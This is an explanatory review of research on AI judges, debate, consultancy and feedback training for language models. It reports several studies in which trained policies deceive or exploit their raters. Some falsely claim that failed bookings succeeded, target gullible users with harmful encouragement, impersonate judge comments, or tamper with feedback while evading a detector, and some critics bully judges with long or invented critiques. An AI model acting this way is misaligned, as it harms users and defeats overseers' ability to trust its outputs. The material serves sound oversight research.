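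A simple model, with invented numbers, shows why the formats differ. Suppose that the judge's impression of an answer is

impression = q + s + d

where q is quality on the criterion that matters, s is what style adds, and d is the judge's current leniency. Two answers both have q = 5, and an assertive tone gives one of them s = 0.2. On a scale of whole numbers, both get a 5. In a comparison, quality and leniency cancel out, so the 0.2 is the only difference left and it decides the verdict. Tripathi and colleagues give a similar explanation, that seeing two answers side by side amplifies small and often unimportant differences.

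Scores have the opposite weakness, because the judge's leniency, d, can change between answers. If the judge scores a good answer (q = 5) when d = 0 and a worse one (q = 4.5) when d = 1, the worse answer gets the higher score. A comparison avoids this error because the judge applies the same leniency to both answers.

Rounding gives only limited protection in training. A policy that found a style that added 0.6 points instead of 0.2 would raise its score from 5 to 6 without improving its answers. The 9% reversal rate shows that rewriting can already distort scores, and training could make such cases much more common. The experiment shows that comparisons are more vulnerable than scores to a single rewriting, which is a milder test than a long search for whatever the judge likes.

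Tripathi and colleagues also showed how a developer could exploit the weakness. They ranked six chatbots by their wins on MT-Bench, used a model to make the three lowest-ranked chatbots' answers more assertive, and ranked all six again. Those three climbed sharply in the ranking based on comparisons but moved less in the ranking based on scores.

Comparisons can also contradict each other. A Llama 3 judge with 8 billion parameters preferred answer A to B and B to C but not A to C in 10.8% of cases, and one with 70 billion parameters did so in 7.6%. When the judges ranked three answers at once, replacing the third answer reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. A reward model that gives each answer one number cannot reproduce either pattern, so it must treat these choices as noise.

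### Scores that depend on the instructions

A score's meaning depends on what the rater was told to look for. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four openly available models recommend drug treatment for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes. The same models then scored all the recommendations on seven questions, such as whether the doses were right. Under one protocol, they gave a score from 0 to 100 based on their own knowledge. Under the other, they marked each item on a checklist written for that patient 0, 1 or 2, and a formula converted the marks into a score out of 100.

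The average score for every question was between 74 and 78 without the checklist and between 27 and 66 with it. The largest drop, about 50 points, was on whether the treatment met Korean health insurance rules. The raters had apparently been giving high marks for compliance without having information about the rules.

Without the checklist, Gemma-4 gave scores about 12 to 15 points higher than Qwen-3.5 did. With it, Gemma-4 was the stricter rater on five of the seven questions, though in some cases by a negligible margin. The checklist also changed which system's recommendations scored higher, from Gemma-4's on all seven questions to Qwen-3.5's on all seven.

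Raters can differ greatly in how they use the scale. Without the checklist, replacing Qwen-3.5 with Gemma-4 as the rater raised scores by about 13 points on average across the seven questions. Under the same protocol, writing recommendations with medical reference documents raised scores only slightly more, by about 13.6 points. A constant shift is harmless if one rater scores every answer, but if different raters score different answers, the reward model may learn differences between raters as well as differences in quality, unless the developer corrects for each rater's average.

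The checklist made it easier to tell good recommendations from weaker ones, widening the gap between those written with and without the reference documents from 10–17 points to 20–72. Baek and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the checklist and what the better-informed recommendations covered, so part of the gap may reflect matching content rather than better treatment. They have not yet compared the scores with clinicians' judgements. The experiment therefore shows that the protocol can reverse a ranking, but not that the checklist's ranking is correct.

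### Consultancy and debate with assigned sides

A checklist helps only when somebody already knows what a good answer contains, but consultancy and debate do not need a checklist. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both protocols on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, whereas earlier work had relied mostly on a single reading-comprehension task. Kenton's experiment on training against a frozen judge followed two years later.

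Each question had two possible answers. In three of the tasks, the debaters and consultants could read an article that the judge could not see, and a program checked their quotations from it. Five other tasks, including ones in mathematics, logic and science, gave everyone the same information, so the judge's only disadvantage was being less capable. The last task added images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants over three rounds, and four models of different strength judged. In consultancy, the consultant defended the right answer in one conversation and the wrong answer in another.

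Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. This is a weak test, because under this design a judge who always sides with the consultant will be correct exactly half the time. A better test is whether judges are more accurate after debate than when answering alone, and the results on that were mixed.

| Judge | Debate against judge alone, article hidden from judge | Debate against judge alone, same information for all |
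|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

The gains in the middle column are unsurprising, since the debaters quoted from an article the judge had never seen. Judges who read the article did better than judges who heard a debate about it. The results in the last column offer little evidence that debaters' arguments can make up for weaker reasoning.

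Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical mistake of its own, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. In theory, an honest debater narrows the dispute until the judge can check the last step, as in the example of counting primes, but in these debates the judge failed at that check.

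Other changes to the procedure made little difference. One round worked about as well as three. Asking the judge to reason step by step before deciding either had no effect or reduced accuracy, perhaps because the judge then relied on its own weaker reasoning instead of the debaters'. More persuasive debaters led to somewhat higher accuracy, mainly when the judge could not see the article.

### Letting the consultant choose its side

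Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that assigning the consultant a side wastes useful information. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and training rewards it for convincing the judge. Let c(true) be how convincing the best argument for the right answer is to this judge, and c(false) the same for the wrong answer. A fully trained consultant that knows both values will defend the truth whenever

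c(true) > c(false)

This holds even if the consultant would rather mislead the judge, because lying would reduce its reward.

Open consultancy can even beat debate if the judge's reactions are erratic. Suppose the true argument scores 0.60 on average for how convincing the judge finds it and the false one scores 0.55, but each score varies unpredictably by up to 0.3 in either direction. If the more convincing argument wins, debate picks the truth only about 58% of the time. A consultant that maximises its average reward always defends the truth, because the true argument is more convincing on average. The example assumes that hearing the arguments together does not change how convincing each one is, which Roger concedes is somewhat unrealistic.

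Debate researchers who replied to the proposal objected most to this assumption. A non-expert judge may accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational, and would have accepted an equally plausible proof that it is irrational. The judge has a reason to look for the mistake only after seeing both proofs. The researchers added that a system trained on debate outcomes can also learn to choose its side, by picking the answer it expects to win with.

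Open consultancy does worst when the judge can't tell good justifications from bad ones at all. A deceptive consultant can mislead such a judge on every question, whereas one assigned a side at random would still argue for the right answer half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew this about the judge should choose at random instead of consulting an AI system.

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy without training any models. They reused their earlier conversations, keeping those in which the consultant happened to defend the answer its model gave when asked directly. The test therefore doesn't cover a consultant that has been trained to persuade the judge. They created "open debate" by selecting one side of each debate in the same way. In tasks where the judge had the same information as the consultants and debaters, the chosen answer was correct for 84% of questions.

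The researchers' first results understated how accurate weak judges were with open consultancy. A reader pointed out that the judges would have done better by trusting the consultant, and the researchers then found a mistake in their code. They had used the weak judge's answer, instead of the stronger model's, to decide which side the consultant would choose. After the correction, weak judges were about as accurate with open consultancy as the strong model was on its own, and more accurate than with open debate.

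Judges were still much more likely to reject a wrong chosen answer after an open debate than after hearing only a consultant. An invented example shows why this advantage matters for the worst case. One judge accepts everything the consultant claims. Another hears a debate, accepts 85% of correct answers and rejects half of the wrong ones. If the AI system is right 84% of the time, the trusting judge is right 84% of the time and the debate judge about 79%. If the system is right only half the time, the trusting judge falls to 50%, but the debate judge falls only to about 68%.

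### Measuring the incentive to be honest

As the example shows, the problem with judge accuracy is that it depends on how honest the AI system happens to be. The agent score difference, which is the reward for arguing for the true answer minus the reward for arguing for the false one, doesn't depend on the system's honesty. In the earlier example from Sudhir and colleagues, with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference was ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29.

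The judge in that example rates both claims as more likely true than false, so it accepts either. Its accuracy is 50% if the system lies half the time and 90% if it lies one time in ten. In both cases, the reward for honesty and the reward for lying differ by 0.29, and training responds to that difference. If the judge assigned both claims a probability of 0.8, its accuracy would still be 90% with the mostly honest system, but the system would earn the same reward whether it lied or not.

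In a debate where both sides argue at the same time, the judge divides its belief between two opposing answers. A belief of 0.8 in the truth leaves 0.2 for the lie, and the difference in log belief is ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, or about 1.39. Judge accuracy and the incentive depend on the same number, so accuracy is a reasonable guide to the incentive. In consultancy the two can differ widely, so comparing the two protocols on judge accuracy is misleading.

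Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models arguing, some of which had a calculator. They reported a version based on squared errors, because the logarithm becomes infinite when the judge gives an answer zero probability. The squared-error version has a maximum of 2.

| Protocol | Average agent score difference |
|---|---|
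| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

When the judge answers alone, the measure is the reward for agreeing with what the judge already believes. Debate improved on this slightly. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, even though the judge could ask questions. Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the conversation gave the consultant more opportunity to manipulate the judge. Their prompts may also have contributed, because they told consultants, but not debaters or the models that wrote a single argument, that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct.

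These averages can hide the cases that matter most. If nine kinds of question have a difference of 1.6 and a tenth has −0.4, the average is 1.4, about the same as for debate in the table. A policy could still learn to be honest on the nine and lie on the tenth. Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the lowest values as well, but leave that to future work.

### When a critic helps

By 2026, researchers could run similar tests with much more capable judges. Elasky and colleagues had one model write a solution to a programming, logic or mathematics problem. A critic then chose whether to agree and gave its reasons. A weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. In the full version, the two sides also exchanged rebuttals. The consultancy versions had no critic, and the first model either defended its solution in further turns or added nothing.

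They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge was right when it gave that verdict with what share of the solutions deserving that verdict received it. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Stronger model / judge | Consultancy, solution only | Full consultancy | Debate without rebuttals | Full debate |
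|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
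| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as gains for debate over full consultancy. Almost all of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions, since they accepted correct ones about as often under both protocols. The critic gave judges concrete grounds for rejecting a solution, such as a test case that made a program fail.

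Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge could check the critic's reasoning. Weaker judges summarised the arguments without testing them, or made arithmetic mistakes when they tried. Even the stronger judges seemed to rely heavily on the critic. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly accepting the critic's opinion without checking it.

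Debate's measured advantage also depends on the baseline. In all three mathematics pairings, judges did worse when the consultant kept defending its solution than when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues found in the transcripts that the longer conversations led judges into false agreement, which fits consultancy's poor results in the earlier test on school mathematics. Debate gave the gpt-oss judge no advantage in mathematics over seeing the solution alone, so one of debate's five gains depends on comparing it with the weaker version of consultancy.

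A commenter objected that macro-F1 favours debate because it penalises judges who accept nearly everything, as judges in consultancy tend to do. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts all of them has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38. The researchers replied with the changes in plain accuracy. Debate improved it by about 11 percentage points in both logic pairings and by 7.6 in code with the larger Qwen models, but by only 2.5 and 5.0 in the two mathematics pairings counted as gains. Debate therefore also improves accuracy, though its benefit in mathematics is smaller than macro-F1 suggests.

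The same commenter questioned whether this was debate, since nobody rewarded the critic for opposing the solution. An honest second opinion from a better-informed model should help a judge who can follow it. A critic that wins when the judge rejects a solution, as in Kenton's training experiment, might also attack correct solutions, and these results do not show whether those attacks would persuade the judge.

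### When fact-checks make the judge worse

In another experiment from 2026, judges chose the wrong answer more often when they could verify a few claims, which should have helped if judges fail because they can't check claims. The experimenter had a model invent three fictional continents, each with a page of history and politics, and wrote 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the page, debated each question, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a plausible wrong one. The judge could not read the page, but could ask a separate model about a limited number of the debaters' claims, and that model answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, over 318 debates for each entry.

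| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, but that test covered only 39 debates. Some of the smaller judge's changes could be due to chance. However, the larger judge's error rate rose more than fourfold after a single check.

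Most of the larger judge's new mistakes began with a misleading answer from the fact-checker. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, so the checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". The judge then counted that answer against the honest debater. In most of the smaller judge's new mistakes, it checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then accepted that debater's whole case.

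A better fact-checker would probably prevent most of the larger judge's mistakes. The smaller judge's mistake is a bigger problem for a worst-case analysis, because a debater could learn to cause it. A dishonest debater that fills its speeches with accurate but irrelevant facts makes the judge more likely to check one of them. The debaters in this experiment could not learn to do this because they received no feedback on which speeches had won.

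### Prompted and trained arguers

All of these studies of consultancy and debate are limited because the models were told to be persuasive but did not search for what would persuade a particular judge. Kenton and colleagues' debates came closest. The debater wrote four versions of each speech and chose the one it considered most persuasive, but this had no substantial effect on the judge's accuracy. The consultant in the image task, by contrast, tried all 58,905 selections of cells on the judge itself before choosing one.

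Most of the models had also been trained to be honest, which may make them less effective when told to defend a falsehood. Both limitations make judges look more reliable than they might be against a system trained to win. Human judges could do even worse, because they have weaknesses that these tests don't cover, such as confirmation bias.

A harder test would have the model write eight arguments for each answer, show all sixteen to the judge, and submit the one the judge found most convincing. Training the consultant on the judge's verdicts would go further and show whether it learns to defend wrong answers that are easier to argue for. If it stayed honest, the experimenter could add a small bonus for wrong answers to find out whether the judge had been rewarding honesty or the consultant had never tried lying.

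## Training a policy on feedback from simulated raters

Unlike the prompted debaters and consultants, a policy in training finds out after every answer whether its arguments worked. Over a long run, it can use this feedback to find weaknesses in the rater that no experimenter thought of.

### Approval from simulated users

Chatbot companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their users at almost no cost. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what a policy would learn from such ratings. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. A second copy of the model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In one setting, GPT-4o-mini took this role because the smaller model was not realistic enough. In each round, the researchers treated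 the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the policy on both, and used the new policy for the next round.

The conversations covered four settings, and the policy learned something harmful in each:

- Therapy. The user describes a problem such as gambling or violent impulses and wants approval for it. The policy learned to give that approval. In one conversation, it praised a pharmacist's plan to sell the pharmacy's medication for gambling money and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.
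- Booking. The user asks for a flight or a restaurant table, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of making it.
- Advice. The user wonders whether to try something risky for the first time, such as online gambling. The policy learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users went ahead more often.
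- Politics. The policy learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion the question implied, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared or grew worse within a few rounds. Models from another family, Gemma 2, learned similar behaviour at sizes up to 27 billion parameters. The booking result resembles Lang and colleagues' example of a software assistant that hides error messages from its log, but here the policy learned its strategy through ordinary training, without anyone computing the best one for it.

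Some of the settings make exploitation easier than it would be in practice. The booking tool always fails, and users in the advice setting who take the risky step have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings. Williams and colleagues also simulated all of their users. Their experiment shows what behavior training on approval can produce, but not how often that behavior would occur in a real product.

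### Why a few gullible users are enough

Most people would not give a chatbot positive feedback for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into gullible ones, who rewarded such encouragement, and independent ones, who did not. Each conversation included a short user profile that hinted at which type the user was. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

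An example with invented ratings shows why such a small share can be enough. Suppose gullible users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while other users rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. If a policy treats everyone alike, encouragement gains 4 points with each gullible user and loses 6 with each of the others, so it raises the policy's average rating only if more than 60% of users are gullible. A policy that can tell the users apart can encourage only the gullible ones, which gains the 4 points and loses nothing, however rare those users are, though it may take longer to learn this from a small group.

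The hint doesn't have to mention gullibility. In a follow-up test, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the policy learned to target users who liked red. In another test, the profiles and opening messages were identical, so the policy could identify gullible users only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with other users.

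Targeted harm is difficult to detect. If 2% of users are gullible and the policy harms all of them and nobody else, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no harm. Average outcome quality barely changes, although quality for the worst-served users falls sharply. Scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little after training, and with 2% gullible users the policy scored the same as the original model.

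Paid raters are less exposed to this kind of targeting because the policy usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. The policy can still learn to exploit weaknesses that most raters share.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two countermeasures. The first was to mix standard safety-training examples into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly. The policy scored better on the public tests, so a developer relying on them might have concluded the problem was solved.

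The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked reliably. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the obvious cases, but the policy still learned harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking setting, they gave the filter a record of the failed booking and instructions that hiding errors from the user counts as deception. The policy stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of them, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination. The filter often missed this. It was in effect a second rater, and the policy learned to exploit its errors too.

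### Rating one action while taking another

A different approach is to remove the reward for corrupting feedback, so that nobody has to detect the corruption. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a protocol that works as follows at each step:

1. The policy draws an action at random from its current probabilities and carries it out.
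2. It draws another action from the same probabilities, independently of the first, and asks the rater about that one.
3. The rater states how much they approve of the action in the question. The action that the policy actually took may distort this rating before it reaches the training algorithm.
4. Training makes the action in the question more or less likely, depending on the rating received.

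Suppose the policy can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to any rating given. If the rater scores the action taken, tampering earns 10 and working earns 1, so the policy learns to tamper. Now suppose the protocol is decoupled, so the rater scores an action chosen independently of the one taken, and the policy currently picks each action half the time. Depending on whether the policy tampered, working is rated 1 or 11, averaging 6, and tampering is rated 0 or 10, averaging 5. Working stays ahead by 1 point, the same as the difference between the ratings the two actions deserve.

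The general argument takes one line. Let k be the action in the question, δ(k) the approval it deserves, c the distortion caused by the action taken, and π(k) the probability that the policy chooses k. The average update is

E[ (δ(k) + c) · ∇log π(k) ] = E[ δ(k) · ∇log π(k) ] + E[c] · E[ ∇log π(k) ]

where ∇log π(k) is the change to the policy's parameters that makes k more likely. The expectation involving c splits into two factors because the policy draws the two actions independently. The last factor is zero, since a policy's probabilities always add up to 1 and can't all rise together. What remains is the average update that training would make without any distortion.

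Uesato and colleagues tested the protocol in a simulated room where an agent collects apples. The room also contains two blocks, and the distance between them stores the feedback the agent receives, so the agent can change that feedback by pushing the blocks. The simulated rater was a network that had already learned the task from the true reward. An episode counted as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

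| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each step, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, stored out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing reward with approval. An agent trained on approval maximises the rating for its current step, so it has no reason to seek out the blocks. It still tampered when it passed the blocks while collecting apples. Decoupling reduced tampering to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that gained nothing from tampering and presumably knocked the blocks by accident. With Q-learning, a different learning method, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

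The detector failed much as the filter for chatbot conversations did. It had caught an earlier tampering agent almost every time, but the agent trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. That agent tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

The proof assumes that an action distorts every rating by the same amount, whichever action the question is about. But some actions may raise only their own ratings. In the example above, suppose tampering adds 10 points to ratings of tampering and nothing to ratings of working. If the policy tampers with probability p, ratings of tampering average 10p and ratings of working average 1, so training reduces tampering if p is below 10% and increases it if p is above 10%. This fits what Uesato and colleagues suspect but have not proved, that decoupling still protects against such actions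 while the policy rarely chooses them.

Flattery is an action of this kind, because a user has to read a flattering answer to rate it, and reading it biases the rating. Decoupling would therefore do little against the policy that encouraged gamblers. It is better suited to a policy that interferes with the feedback system itself or gradually turns its user into a more generous rater. It also requires raters who can accurately judge actions whose results they never see.

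### Feedback after the consequences

Gullible and sensible users alike have to guess how an answer will turn out when they rate it immediately, and a chatbot can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, move the rating to a point after the consequences. Real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful to wait for, so they simulate them:

1. A simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see their features.
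2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A world model, here a language model that predicts what happens next, reveals the result, such as whether the new television has the resolution the customer wanted. It does this without seeing what the chatbot said.
4. A simulated rater compares two such episodes, knowing how each one ended.

Llama 3.1 70B served as the customer, the world model and the rater, and the chatbots were smaller Llama models. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course. In the shopping task, they scored outcome quality as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer needed. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 product was suitable scored 0.8.

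Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the chatbot says so, the customer leaves and the outcome quality is 0. If it falsely says a television has 8K, the customer is pleased for the moment, but the outcome quality is −1. Chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to make such false claims, and satisfaction rose throughout training while outcome quality fell below zero. With hindsight ratings, both rose together. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same contrast.

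Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the shopping chatbots. Each person chose from a few set questions, received an answer generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service before and after learning the result.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
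| Outcome quality | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why timing matters. A company that asked customers for a rating at the end of the chat would have found no real difference between the two chatbots.

The method requires the simulated result to be independent of the chatbot's claims. If the world model read the conversation, it might also treat the 8K resolution as real. Liang and colleagues stress that an independent world model can make mistakes without rewarding the chatbot for false claims, since describing a product as better than it is won't change the simulated result.

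That argument applies to what the chatbot says about a product, but not to which product it recommends. If the world model overrates one brand, a chatbot can earn higher ratings by steering customers to that brand, without saying anything false. The shopping task left little room for this because a fixed list of features determined whether a purchase was suitable. It could matter more for medical or financial advice, where the world model would have to predict less predictable events.

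The consequences also have to be visible within the simulation. With hindsight, a rater would quickly notice a false claim that a flight was booked, but would be less likely to notice a problem with a chatbot that agrees with every political opinion, because the user may never experience a bad result. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

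### Debate training on mathematics problems

An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), reported that judges became more accurate as the debaters trained through self-play. The debaters argued assigned sides on reading-comprehension questions, so the result is about the judge's verdicts, not whether a policy gives better answers after debate training.

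In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues measured the policy's own answers. The policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, solved problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The policy began slightly below that level but soon surpassed it. The researchers intended this because they wanted to imitate people supervising a system more capable than themselves.

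In debate, one model played both roles, writing solutions in half of its training attempts and critiques in the other half. It could reason before each turn, and neither the judge nor the opponent saw that reasoning. For comparison, the researchers also trained the policy with the judge alone and with the reference answers as the reward. Training on the reference answers gives a rough upper limit for what a judge could achieve.

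| Source of the reward | Highest share of new problems solved |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the reference answers, a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. The evidence comes from four debate runs, three runs with the judge alone and one with the reference answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher. They warn that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although they mostly succeed or fail together.

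After the peak, accuracy soon began to fall with the judge alone, but with debate it stayed near its highest level for the rest of training. Developers can stop training at the peak only if they know the right answers, in which case they have little need for a judge. A protocol that maintains its accuracy is therefore more useful in practice than one with a slightly higher peak.

### How the judge held up

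Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of how well its verdicts match the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[ (TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN) ]

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

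Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of the correct ones and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge's coefficient is about 0.61. If the policy then learns to write more persuasive wrong solutions, the judge might accept 27 of the 30. It would then accept 90% of both correct and wrong solutions, so its coefficient would fall to 0, while the policy's average reward would rise from 0.72 to 0.90. Plain accuracy would fall only from 84% to 66%, which would make the judge look better than it is.

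The real judge's coefficient declined steadily when it worked alone and stayed stable for much longer with debate. Without a critic, the policy learned to add comments to its solutions written as if by the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training. The policy also claimed authority, skipped steps and declared problems to be flawed. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

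With debate, the policy still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the impersonation. Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why debate kept the judge reliable. The critic may help partly by making it risky to rely on rare tricks that fool the judge, as the opponent seemed to do in the image task.

Two other results suggest why the judge was so easy to exploit when used alone. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy trained with reference answers did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones, but the gap was far smaller for the policy trained with the judge. The researchers suggest this is because a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while a mathematical method works only on some.

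In a preliminary test, the policy exploited the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it judged solutions one at a time. Tripathi and colleagues had found comparisons easier to mislead with a single rewriting, and this test suggests the same is true under training. Asking the policy to write its solution in short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, also led to lower accuracy than the ordinary format.

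### A weaker judge and a policy told to mislead

To test whether debate would help a less capable judge, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, which left it hardly able to solve a problem by itself. Without a critic, the policy quickly exploited this judge. A critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the policy answer the critique slowed it further. With that extra turn, the policy nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with the stronger judge and a single critique. The extra turn did not help with the stronger judge, which was already resisting exploitation.

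The debates were poor. The weakened judge's critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the policy had misread the question. In its reply, the policy used bold type, capital letters and accusations. The judge focused more on the mathematics after the reply than after the critique alone, so the extra turn seems to have helped despite these tactics.

In another test, the researchers told the policy to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction with or without a critic, and peak accuracy was close to that of a policy with normal instructions. Apparently, the easiest way to win was to ignore the instruction and solve the problem. The judge remained more reliable with a critic than without one. The researchers call this a mild test, since a prompt is easier to undo than a habit learned in training.

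### A critic that exploits the judge

In preliminary runs of debate training without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe the longer text. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. They think this happens by default in debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

The critic has an advantage partly because it moves second. It can tailor its attack to the finished solution, while the policy has to write a solution that survives any attack. The researchers accept some unfairness because they keep only the first answer after training and discard the critic, so a dishonest critique does no harm if it pushes the policy towards better solutions. But if the critic always wins, correct and incorrect solutions both get zero reward and the policy learns nothing about mathematics.

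Limiting the length of critiques solved the immediate problem. The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded them. Accuracy was similar at all three limits and remained stable at 150 words, even though the critic was more aggressive at that length and occasionally dominated. Nobody knows whether a different judge or a harder task would require a different limit.

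The word limit protects the judge from long, empty critiques, but some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. A subtle gap in a long proof may be one of them. The critic would then have to leave out detail the judge needs to check the objection, even though the judge most needs help with errors like this.

It also didn't make the critic honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, which it did often early in training but rarely by the end, because every vote against the solution still raised its reward. It pointed out missing steps, but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

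Training the critic by rewarding it for the truth was difficult. In a separate test with known answers, the critic learned fairly well to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task. It improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict, so a lack of knowledge was evidently not the main obstacle. The researchers suggest that the judge may be too inconsistent to learn from, or may change its verdict too rarely.

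### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment from 2026, in which debate raised the policy's accuracy but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. The experiment used easier competition problems, with Qwen3-30B as both players and Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker judge. With that judge, debate produced more accurate solutions than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on the true answers. After about 50 updates in the longer debate format, the judge began to reject far more correct solutions. The critic had learned to use strong language to call every solution incomplete or inadequate. It often agreed with the solution in its first turn, then attacked it in its last, when the policy could no longer reply.

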